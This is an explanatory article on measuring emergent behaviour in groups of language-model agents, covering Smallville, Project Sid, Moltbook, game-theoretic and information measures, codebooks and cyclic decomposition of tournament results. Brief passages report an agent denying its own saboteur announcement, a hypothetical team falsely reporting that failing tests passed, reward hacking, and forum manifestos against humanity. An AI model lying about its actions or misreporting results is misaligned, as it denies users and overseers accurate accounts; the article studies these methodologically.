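# Measuring emergent behaviour in groups of AI agents with game theory and multi-agent metrics

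## Why emergent behaviour is hard to judge from examples

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment by making moves, sending messages or using tools. Since 2023, researchers and companies have run groups of these agents, from a couple of dozen to tens of thousands, in simulated towns, video games and online forums. Reports describe agents that organise parties, divide up work, pay taxes and spread religions. This is commonly called emergent behaviour, meaning a property of a group that arises from its members' interaction and that no member has alone. The usual example is the shape of a flock of birds.

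Whether a group of agents shows emergent behaviour is a question of fact, but much of the evidence so far consists of isolated examples. Someone reads through a long log, finds a striking exchange and reports it. Readers who see only that exchange cannot tell whether it happened once or constantly, whether a single agent would have done the same, or whether the experimenters built it into the setup. Quantitative measures are meant to help answer these questions. Many of the useful ones come from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each participant's result depends on everyone's choices, and from information theory, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another.

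### Two early societies

In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents running on ChatGPT into a simulated village called Smallville for two game days. They started one agent, Isabella, with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, with a plan to run for mayor. Isabella then invited friends and customers, another agent helped decorate the café, and five agents turned up to the party.

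Park and colleagues describe this as a story, but they also measured it. The number of agents who could report the party rose from one to 13, and the number who could report Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight. The researchers traced every such answer to a conversation in the agent's memory. The share of pairs in which each agent knew of the other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 agents.

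The counts have no baseline. Thirteen out of 25 could be a lot or a little, depending on how far news would travel among agents that only repeated the last thing they heard. The paper includes a controlled experiment with 100 human judges, but they ranked individual agents' interview answers for believability, so the experiment didn't test how the village behaved as a group. Park and colleagues also suspected that the model's training made the agents too agreeable. Isabella, for example, rarely turned down a suggestion, even when it suited her badly. The party is therefore weaker evidence of social organisation than it would be if the agents were more inclined to refuse. Seven of the twelve agents Isabella invited stayed away, including four who had expressed interest.

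*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) moved the idea into Minecraft and scaled it up to hundreds of agents. Its experiments vary a good deal in quality. In one, 30 agents with identical personalities and a shared goal took on different roles, such as farmer, miner and guard. When the researchers removed the software module that let agents form profiles of one another, the roles became uniform and no longer persisted. In another, agents voted on a tax law and then paid roughly what the new law required. When the researchers kept the law fixed, payments stayed flat. Both experiments had real controls, with three or four repeats each.

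The steady rise in religious converts that the paper reports is partly a product of the counting rule. It comes from a single run of 500 agents, in which the researchers had placed 20 Pastafarian priests with a strong motivation to convert others. They counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any agent that said only "Pasta" or "Spaghetti" as an indirect one. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the total could not fall. Even an agent that mentioned the Spaghetti Monster to mock it would have counted permanently as a convert.

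Some limits of these early systems came from the models, which have since improved. *Project Sid* lists poor vision and spatial reasoning among its main obstacles; by October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) had reported the result its title describes. Better models may even produce more good stories about groups of agents, but they don't settle how strong such stories are as evidence.

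### A survey of the evidence, and a reply

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, examined more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour in groups of language models. Only a few of these papers defined clear metrics for it. Most assessed the behaviour qualitatively and reported the most notable instances.

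They object that the field has no definition of emergent behaviour that is independent of the system under study, and therefore no proper benchmarks. They also suggest that the behaviours may simply be what a powerful general-purpose model produces when someone prompts it to be a villager, in which case the group adds nothing. Loose prompts, hallucinations and faulty memory also make it harder to tell coordination (dependence between agents' choices that helps them reach an outcome) from coincidence.

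The survey's counting is weak. It gives no figure for "a few", and its appendix lists the search tools but not the papers, so nobody can check how it sorted them. It is also a little harsh on its main examples, since it calls the Minecraft results primarily observational and doesn't mention the frozen tax law. Its general complaint still seems right, because most of the numbers in the Smallville study, and the religion figures in the Minecraft study, describe what happened without testing any explanation of it.

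La Malfa and colleagues call for quantifiable metrics rooted in established multi-agent research. Their position paper cites four works but does not explain them or match them to particular claims, so readers who want a full set of measures have to assemble it themselves. One of the four, a 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues on open-ended learning in symmetric zero-sum games, represents a population's results against itself as a geometric object called a gamescape. This approach suits contests with winners and losers, but it can't show whether a village of agents has a religion. Two others are benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The last concerns formal verification of systems that agents can enter and leave.

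The paper also presents the argument against its own position, which is that benchmarking emergent behaviour misses the point. Biologists recognise flocking and the organisation of ant colonies by watching them, and economists recognise market trends and crashes in much the same way. On this view, emergent behaviour is any complex and surprising behaviour that a system shows in the long run and that nobody programmed or predicted.

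*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents that leave written artefacts in a shared world, argues that a hand-made metric fixes in advance the dimensions along which behaviour can vary, which conflicts with the aim of finding something new. It instead uses an "AI Anthropologist", a language model that reads the logs and summarises what happened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, argues that open-ended simulations need different evaluation methods from systems with assigned roles, and that claims of emergence or collective intelligence need critical scrutiny.

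It is fair to object that no list of metrics covers behaviour nobody anticipated, and that people still have to interpret the numbers. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated worlds of ten agents for 15 days and scored them on eleven indicators, such as survivors, crimes and the share of votes in favour of proposals. They call the result a "deliberately partial scorecard". In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world, 98% of votes were in favour, which counts as rubber-stamping on their own scale, yet they describe that world as stable deliberative governance because the agents voted so often. They ran each configuration several times and found the broad pattern consistent, but they report only one representative run for each, so readers cannot tell how much of a difference between worlds, such as ten survivors in one and three in another, is due to chance.

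The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks, however. Biologists can watch flocks form over and over, and birds have no descriptions of flocking to copy. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about parties, elections and religions, so a group that produces one of these may be reproducing what the models learned. *Project Sid* acknowledges that agents built on such models therefore cannot show institutions like democracy or money emerging from nothing. Human operators can also write messages for some of the agents, which has no equivalent in an ant colony.

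### What watching can establish

That last difficulty was easy to see on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its accounts had founded a crustacean religion and posted manifestos against humanity. The Associated Press story *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) mentioned the religion and a plot to overthrow humans in its headline, but its opening lines noted that some people appeared to be posing as agents.

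In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out who had started the viral episodes. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so regular gaps between posts suggest an agent running on its own, and irregular gaps suggest a person prompting it. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but scores 1.30. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, Li's threshold for autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, the threshold for human influence.

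None of the six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four traced to accounts with irregular timing or faded sharply after a platform restart, one was prompted by the platform's design, and one was mixed. Human involvement is inferred from timestamps, and Li's cross-checks give that inference limited support because neither promotional content nor the characteristics of the owners' accounts was significantly associated with the timing score. The main support is that accounts with irregular timing came back first after a 44-hour shutdown. Human involvement looks likely in most of these episodes but is not proved in any.

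Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, put a more basic question to the same platform: were the agents responding to each other at all? They took about 50,000 comments and measured each one's word overlap with the post above it, then subtracted its average overlap with ten random posts:

specificity = J(comment, own post) − average of J(comment, random post)

Here J is the number of content words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct content words across both. A comment that would fit equally well under any post scores zero. They found that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post, and that only 5% of all comments replied to another comment. Word overlap misses paraphrase, so they repeated the test with a measure of meaning. Among comments with no overlapping words, 29% were related to their post, which weakens the result but doesn't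 overturn it. Most agents varied their wording a great deal from one comment to the next, so a screenshot of a few comments would have looked like a lively discussion.

Observation is still useful, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, even one that no metric was designed to detect. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and work on open-ended goals. In a game of sabotage, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was that day's saboteur and then denied having said so. A second agent produced the timestamped logs, but by the end of the day the group had still lost confidence in its own records. This case shows that access to a log does not guarantee that a group will keep its account of events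 straight.

The same game shows the limits of a single example. An agent running on DeepSeek read a hidden message into the untidy indentation of code by another agent, GPT-5, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The vote needed a group, but DeepSeek might have misread the code even with nobody to discuss it with. The only way to know is to test DeepSeek alone on the same code many times. Kozobarich is clear that the Village is closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. Field notes of this kind can provide candidates for emergent behaviour. Finding out how often the behaviour occurs, what causes it and whether it depends on the interaction requires comparison and counting, which require some definitions.

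### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's payoff depends on the choices of all players. The payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that player, such as points, money or finished tasks. Suppose one agent has to pass a file to another, and each picks folder A or folder B without asking the other. If they pick the same folder, the handover works and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise each gets 0.

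A pure strategy fixes one option, such as "always A". A mixed strategy picks at random with set probabilities, say A 70% of the time and B 30%. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs from each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Against a partner who picks A 70% of the time, the average payoff is 0.7 for picking A and 0.3 for picking B. The best response is therefore to pick A every time, since matching the partner's 70–30 mix would average only 0.58.

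A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In the folder game, "both A" and "both B" are equilibria. There is also a less obvious third, in which each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. Against a coin-tosser, A and B each give an expected payoff of 0.5, so neither player gains by changing, even though the pair averages half of what it could have had. An equilibrium can therefore be stable and still be a bad outcome. When a game has several equilibria, the definition alone is not enough to predict which one a group will reach.

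In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. In a symmetric game both players have the same options, and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. The folder game is symmetric but not zero-sum. A penalty kick in football is zero-sum but not symmetric, because the kicker and the goalkeeper have different jobs. Rock-paper-scissors is both. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

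| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry in the rock-paper-scissors payoff matrix is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, so u(a, b) = −u(b, a), where u(a, b) is the payoff for playing a against b. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 0.25 per round. This profit is the agent's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game (zero here). An agent has zero exploitability only if it plays each move a third of the time, and two players who both do this are in equilibrium.

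In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself. Its average payoff in a symmetric zero-sum game is then zero, whether it is an expert or always picks rock, so self-play scores don't measure strength. In the folder game, self-play scores overstate how well an agent coordinates with others. An agent that always picks A scores a perfect 1 with its copies, as does one that always picks B, but the two score 0 when paired with each other. Cross-play, which tests an agent with independently made partners, reveals this failure.

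### Entropy and mutual information

Many claims about groups concern whether the members' behaviour hangs together, with no obvious payoff to compute. Information theory covers these cases. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over all values x of the variable X, and p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. *Project Sid* applied entropy to roles. Thirty farmers have a role entropy of 0 bits, while thirty agents spread evenly over six roles have log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

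Entropy measures only variety. Thirty agents that picked their roles at random, without interacting, would score nearly as high, so the comparison with agents lacking the social module matters more than the entropy figure itself. Shekkizhar and Earle likewise found high variety on a forum where most comments had little to do with the posts above them. The median word entropy there was 8.36 bits per agent, as varied as an even choice among about 330 words.

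Mutual information is the measure for two variables together. It gives the number of bits that knowing one of them tells about the other, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose one agent flips a fair coin and a second agent copies the result. Each agent's choice has 1 bit of entropy, and the pair also has only 1 bit, because it is always heads-heads or tails-tails. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the second agent flips its own coin instead, the pair has 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. If the second agent copies but gets one flip in ten wrong, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

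Mutual information can easily mislead. If both agents always choose heads, they agree every time, yet their mutual information is 0 because neither choice varies. If both instead base their choice on the same coin flip, posted on a noticeboard, their mutual information is one bit, the same as if one had copied the other, although neither has influenced the other. Agents built on the same language model are often in a similar position, because their shared training can lead them to make matching choices without influencing each other.

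Which measure to reach for depends on the claim. For the claims that people most often make about groups of agents, the match is roughly this:

| Claim | Kind of measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is stronger | Evaluation matrix (each agent's score against each other agent); exploitability | Results across many opponents, including one that plays a best response |
| The agents cooperate | Welfare efficiency | The group's total payoff with the worst and best attainable totals |
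| The agents collude | Gains over the competitive outcome | The colluders' payoffs with those of independent competitors, and the cost to outsiders |
| The agents coordinate | Mutual information; influence between agents | One agent's choices with and without a change in another's |
| The group is more than the sum of its parts | Synergy (information available only from several agents together) | What the agents reveal jointly with what each reveals alone |
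| The population shares a convention | Share of agents using each option, over time and across runs | The option that each separate population settles on, where several are equally good |

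## Turning an observation into a claim that can fail

Suppose four language-model agents share a code repository and a group chat, and a user asks them to fix a bug. The tests fail, two of the agents discuss the failure in the chat, and the user gets a final report that the tests passed. Somebody posts the log as an example of AI agents conspiring against their user.

Nothing could count against that description as it stands. A hundred honest runs afterwards would leave the episode just as striking. To get a claim that can fail, a researcher has to settle five things before collecting new runs:

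| What to settle | In this example |
|---|---|
| Property of the group | The report says the tests passed, although an agent had already opened a log showing that they failed |
| Members | Four copies of one named model with the same tools, and no human messages after the first request |
| Time span | From the request to the final report, at most 60 messages |
| Comparison | One agent with the same tools and the same total budget |
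| Refuting result | Over the planned runs, groups file false reports no more often than single agents |

The definition of the property covers the report and the log but not the conversation. If it required two agents to talk about the failure, a single agent could never have the property, and the groups would win the comparison by definition. The time span matters because longer runs give an event more chances to happen. The original episode can't be part of the test because it suggested the claim.

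### What "emergent" can mean

The word "emergent" has several meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. La Malfa and colleagues mention the distinction between weak and strong emergence. A weakly emergent phenomenon follows from the underlying system, even if running the system is the only practical way to discover it, while a strongly emergent one requires new laws or assumptions. There is no obvious reason to look for strong emergence in groups of language-model agents, because everything they do comes from the models' outputs, the environment's code and what people type in.

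In research on single language models, "emergent" usually describes an ability that appears as models get larger. Some of these jumps may be artefacts of the metric. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per digit, it scores about 60%. The score jumps although accuracy per digit improved only modestly, and counting correct digits instead would remove the jump. The same can happen with team scores. A project that needs all ten agents to finish their parts will seem to start succeeding suddenly as the agents get more reliable, even if the way they interact doesn't change.

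Claims about emergence in agent societies concern properties that arise from interaction, so neither a model's size nor an observer's surprise is evidence for them. La Malfa and colleagues want a falsifiable definition and suggest borrowing one from economics, where emergent phenomena are outcomes that the theory can explain. For agents, these would be phenomena related to their objectives. In the paper's example, agents have to maximise productivity and one of them finds a way to hack the reward. Reward hacking is measurable, but an agent can also do it alone, so attributing it to the group requires a comparison with agents working alone. Another criterion, from information theory, is whether the group carries information that its members lack.

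### Emergence as a threshold on group size

Researchers who verify robot swarms have made one version of the idea exact. Formal verification means proving that a system has a property by reasoning about everything the system could do, instead of watching a sample of runs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, call a property φ emergent if there is a threshold t such that

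S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ t

S(n) is the swarm with n robots, and ⊨ means that the property holds in it. A simple rule might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh is added. Flocking would then be emergent only if it returned at some larger size and held at every size above that.

Checking every swarm size one at a time would never end, so the method looks for a size beyond which adding robots doesn't change whether the property holds. It tracks individually the few robots named in the property. For all the others, it records only which states at least one robot occupies, which gives a single finite model for swarms of any size. It then cuts off paths that repeat the same loop more times than could affect whether the property holds, and counts how many robots would be enough to produce all the remaining behaviour. From that number on, the property either holds in every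 swarm or fails in every swarm, so checking a swarm of that size gives the answer for all larger ones.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a simplified version of Beta, an algorithm for gathering robots together. On a 5-by-5 grid that wraps around at the edges, the number was 16. They asked whether every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. This property fails at 16 robots and therefore at every larger number, which simulations could not have established however many robots they included. It is therefore not an emergent property of Beta.

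The formal definition is looser than the intuition behind it because it doesn't require the property to fail in small groups. A property that holds for every group size from one robot upwards therefore also counts as emergent. To cover only properties that no member has alone, the definition would also need to require that the property fails at n = 1.

*Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) extends the approach to agents that choose at random, which brings it a little closer to language models. In the test case, ant-like agents leave marks on a grid and move to the neighbouring cell with the fewest marks, breaking ties at random. On a 3-by-3 grid, 38 agents are enough to visit every cell within seven time steps with a probability of at least 95%, and 51 are enough for 99%, though smaller groups might also be enough. On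 a 10-by-10 grid, the program took about four seconds to establish that a much weaker coverage property is emergent, but timed out before finding a threshold.

Two related lines of work deal with other kinds of uncertainty about the number of agents. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) covers properties that hold however many agents there are. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers systems that agents can join and leave while the system is running, as on Moltbook. Both problems are undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can solve every case, and the complete methods work only for restricted classes of system.

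These methods are poorly suited to language models. The proofs require a written rule for what an agent may do in each state and where each action leads. For a language-model agent, the state includes all the text in its context, and the actions include any message it could write. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different twenty-word messages. In the swarm models, an agent can also react to which actions others take but not directly to how many others take them, whereas a language model may well respond differently to one objection than to nine. It is also hard to see how to write "the agents founded a religion" as a formula.

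The form of the claim does carry over to AI agents. A researcher can predict that groups of eight or more will settle on one file format within 100 messages in at least 95% of runs, and then test groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Success at 8, 16 and 32 wouldn't prove the claim for 64, but a clear failure at 64 would refute it. If the agents only choose from a short menu, a researcher could estimate the probability of each choice and prove the claim for a model swarm whose agents choose with those probabilities. The proof would apply to the real agents only as far as the estimates are accurate.

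### From transcripts to counts

A script can often detect the property. In the repository example, it could compare the final report with the test log. Other properties, such as whether an agent hid a failure or misunderstood it, need a reader. For these judgments, social scientists use a codebook, a list of labels, each with a definition and examples of what does and doesn't qualify. At least two coders then label the same transcripts separately, ideally without knowing which condition each transcript came from.

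MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is a codebook of this kind. It has 14 failure modes in three categories, including failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and wrongly approving bad output. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces (logs of complete runs) and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

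κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders look for deliberate concealment in 200 runs. Each marks four runs, but they agree on only two of them. They also agree on the 194 runs that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 196 out of 200, or 98%. Two coders who each marked 2% of runs at random would agree 96.08% of the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. Raw agreement is high mainly because most runs are easy cases that neither coder marked, even though the coders disagree on half of the runs each one marked.

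MAST's agreement of 0.88 is high, but 15 traces are few for 14 codes. A failure that occurs in one trace in fifty has about a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 15, which would leave the coders' agreement on it untested. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of what agents lose by having to coordinate, did better by reporting agreement among four experts separately for each dimension they scored.

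Most researchers who use MAST have a language model label the traces, because reading thousands of them is slow. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, gave several judge models the same final answers and the same definitions of failure, but the models disagreed about the finer labels. Agreement between human coders is therefore weak evidence that an automated judge is reliable, and researchers need to check the judge's labels against human labels for each code.

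Comparing rates from the same judge is safer than relying on absolute rates. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST's original prompt with GPT-5 mini as the judge, and found that the share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0% after training. A judge that is too strict would inflate both figures, so the drop is more informative than either figure alone. The study also measured whether agents had shared particular private facts, which leaves less room for interpretation than whether an agent "withheld information".

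The denominator matters too. La Malfa and colleagues, citing MAST, report that 37% of failures in these systems come from misalignment or poor coordination between agents. That is a share of failures, while the 67.8% is a share of conversations, each of which can have several labels, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a trend.

Neither figure shows the base rate, which is how often the same behaviour occurs in successful runs. Suppose agents wrongly approve bad output in 90% of a team's failed runs and in 50% of its successful ones. Someone who read only the failed runs would see the problem in nearly all of them and might well conclude that it was the cause, although half of the successful runs had it too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to language models carrying out investigations, compared failed traces with successful ones and concluded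 that verification failures strongly predict task failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its taxonomy doesn't capture every issue in correct runs, and warns against treating automated labels as definitive explanations.

A codebook may also fail to fit a new setting. MAST comes from systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different parties and keep their own private contexts. Three of MAST's codes, including conversation reset, cannot occur in that setting, so a count of zero for them would not indicate how well the agents worked. Other codes change their meaning. Withholding information, for example, is part of an agent's job when it keeps its client's price limit from the other side's agent.

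Once the coders have settled their disagreements, the result is a count with a margin of error. Say they confirm concealment in three of the 200 runs, or 1.5%. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.2% to 3.2%, and a negative rate makes no sense. The Wilson interval behaves better for rare events:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.015, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be anywhere from one run in 200 to one in 23. The formula assumes that runs are independent, so three episodes within a single run would not count as three. The interval also covers only sampling error, not disagreement between the coders. If they had accepted all six runs that either of them marked, the rate would have been 3%.

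Now suppose that 200 runs with a single agent contain no concealment. If groups and single agents were equally likely to conceal failures, all three episodes would still occur in the same set of runs about a quarter of the time. The claim has not failed, but a difference of three to zero gives it very little support, and the sensible next step is more runs.

### Choosing a setting that needs coordination

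Even a careful count of successes is weak evidence of coordination if the agents could have succeeded without it. For years, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was a popular test of cooperation between learning programs. Each program controls one unit in a small army and sees only part of the battlefield. Together they fight an army run by the game's built-in AI. Winning takes manoeuvres that look like teamwork, such as several units firing at one enemy together.

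Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained programs that could not observe allies or enemies and received only the identity of the unit they controlled and the number of time steps that had passed. On several maps, these blind programs did as well as programs with normal observations, and on others they did worse but still won often. They failed entirely on only four maps. Because each map always started with the same units in the same places, the programs could mostly repeat a memorised sequence of moves. Training had already coordinated these sequences, so no program had to react to other units during the battle.

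The blind programs also received a list of the actions available at each moment. A unit can attack only an enemy within range, so the list revealed something about enemy positions. This makes the result a little less striking than "only the time step" suggests, but the extra information probably doesn't explain it. When Ellis and colleagues randomised the teams and starting positions in SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, the blind program could not learn a good policy on any map.

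Randomness makes agents use their observations without making them need each other. Ellis and colleagues argue that agents need each other only when one sees something that matters to another's choice and that the other neither knows nor can work out from its own view. They built a version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy was sure to see it, and removed the list of available actions, which had been revealing the hidden information. The programs came close to solving some maps when every unit could see every enemy in range, but struggled to do even modestly well when only the first spotter was sure to see it. The gap between the two conditions shows how much the programs' performance depends on information that teammates hold.

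Three versions of the same check would work on language-model agents. The one that takes the least compute is a replay, in which a researcher records the actions from a successful run and repeats them in fresh runs without calling a model. Replays can break for trivial reasons, such as a changed file name, so the second version uses live agents. These agents get their instructions, their role and the turn number, but their observations and messages come from an unrelated run. In the third version, agents keep their own observations and lose only the messages from others.

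The blind agents need a fair chance to succeed, because their success would show that the setting is weak. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs on the task. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to let it read transcripts of earlier successful runs and write a plan before it starts. Without this preparation, the model might fail only because its input is confusing.

If ordinary agents finish 82 of 100 runs and a replay finishes 78, the task hardly requires agents to look at anything, so the 82 is not evidence of coordination. If the replay finishes 5 but agents without messages finish 80, agents need to observe their surroundings but not to talk. A researcher who wants to study communication would then have to change the task, usually by randomising who knows what. In the folder game, two agents that both default to folder A succeed every time without messages. If a random draw decides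 which of two folders works and only one agent sees the draw, the other can succeed no more than half the time without a message. With ten folders, the limit falls to one time in ten.

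## Separating strength from cycles in zero-sum contests

Ranking a whole group of agents by strength may not be meaningful. A leaderboard gives each agent one number, on the assumption that agents with higher numbers tend to beat agents with lower ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. If a tournament between language-model agents contains many such cycles, an agent's rank depends largely on which other agents entered.

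*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) showed how to split a group's results into a part that ratings explain and a part that consists of cycles. The paper focused on training, where a program that learns by self-play can cycle, getting better against its latest version and worse against older ones. The same mathematics is useful for measurement, as long as the game is symmetric and zero-sum.

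### Scores and the evaluation matrix

The starting point is a score for each pair of agents:

φ(v, w) = P(v beats w) − ½

An agent that wins 80% of its games against another scores 0.3, and one that wins half scores 0. A draw can count as half a win. Swapping the two agents flips the sign of the score, as with the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors. This property, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), is called antisymmetry. The score applies to the whole agent, including its prompt and tools, so the same language model with a new prompt needs a new row in the table.

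Suppose A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. The evaluation matrix gives the score of each row's agent against each column's agent:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.067 |
| **B** | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.033 |
| **C** | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.033 |

The averages include each agent's score of zero against its own copy. A has the best average, and B and C tie for last, yet C usually beats A.

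### The transitive and cyclic parts

A game is transitive, in the sense that Balduzzi and colleagues use, if each agent has a rating f and every score is a difference between two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A game is cyclic if every agent's scores average zero, so that its losses cancel its wins. Every evaluation matrix splits uniquely into a transitive matrix and a cyclic matrix. The transitive matrix contains the scores predicted for every pair when each agent's average score is used as its rating. Subtracting it from the evaluation matrix leaves the cyclic matrix.

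| Pair | Score | Predicted by ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each agent would beat the next one 70% of the time. The size of each part is measured by the sum of its squared entries. For the scores, this sum is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, of which the ratings account for 0.02 and the cycle for 0.12. The cycle is therefore 86% of the total, so a leaderboard of these three agents would leave out most of the pattern in their results.

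The transitive part equals the number of agents times the sum of their squared averages, which here is 3 × (0.067² + 0.033² + 0.033²) = 0.02. Readers can therefore also calculate it from the averages alone when a paper publishes each agent's record but not the full matrix.

A large cyclic share doesn't always mean there is a cycle. Suppose X beats Y 51% of the time, Y beats Z 90% of the time, and X beats Z 51% of the time. The order is X, Y, Z, but the cyclic part still makes up a third of the matrix's squared norm. This is because no set of ratings can explain why Y beats Z easily while X barely beats either of them.

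The choice of score also affects how much of a game is counted as cyclic. In the Elo model, which chess federations use for their ratings, the odds multiply along a ladder. If X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, X should beat Z 98.8% of the time. The scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.488. A transitive game would need the last score to be 0.8, the sum of the first two, but no score can exceed 0.5. About 6% of this ladder is therefore counted as cyclic, even though it contains no cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues offer a second score, the logarithm of the odds, which makes the ladder purely transitive. On that scale the A, B, C example is 83% cyclic, so the conclusion there doesn't depend much on the choice of score. However, the log-odds score is infinite whenever one agent wins every game. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge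 Theory* (2026) builds the same split into a statistical rating model, which is one way to handle sparse records.

### Gamescapes and their dimension

Each row of the matrix can be treated as a point whose coordinates are that agent's scores. Playing A half the time and B half the time gives the point midway between their rows. The points that all such mixtures can reach form the shape Balduzzi and colleagues call the empirical gamescape. For A, B and C it is a triangle. For a purely transitive group it is a line, because an agent with a higher rating does better against every opponent by the same amount.

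Adding a copy of an existing agent to the tournament leaves the gamescape essentially unchanged but changes the averages. With a second copy of C, A's average falls from 0.067 to 0.025 and B's rises from −0.033 to 0.025, so A loses its lead. The cyclic share also rises from 86% to 95%, even though no agent plays differently. Anyone who reports a cyclic share for language models should therefore say how many entries come from the same model.

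Drawing the gamescape never takes more dimensions than the rank of the evaluation matrix, meaning the number of independent rows. The example matrix has rank 2. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with populations of 40 agents whose gamescapes fit into one or two dimensions. A low rank suggests that a few strategic differences account for all the results.

Rank is hard to interpret, however. An antisymmetric matrix always has an even rank, so a simple ladder has rank 2, the same as rock-paper-scissors. Long cycles don't necessarily need many dimensions either. The paper says that the longest cycle sets a minimum for the dimension, and gives a rank of n − 1 or n − 2 for a ring of n agents. This holds if agents that aren't neighbours in the ring draw with each other, but not in the paper's own "disc game", where each agent is a point in a disc and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Any number of agents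 can sit around the edge of the disc, each beating the next, and the rank is still 2. Random error in measured win rates also gives almost any matrix the highest rank it can have, so researchers have to decide which dimensions are too small to count.

### Comparing populations

If no agent is best, it can make more sense to assess a group. For example, two people could each choose agent A, B or C to play for them, without seeing the other's choice. In the Nash equilibrium of this game, each person picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2.

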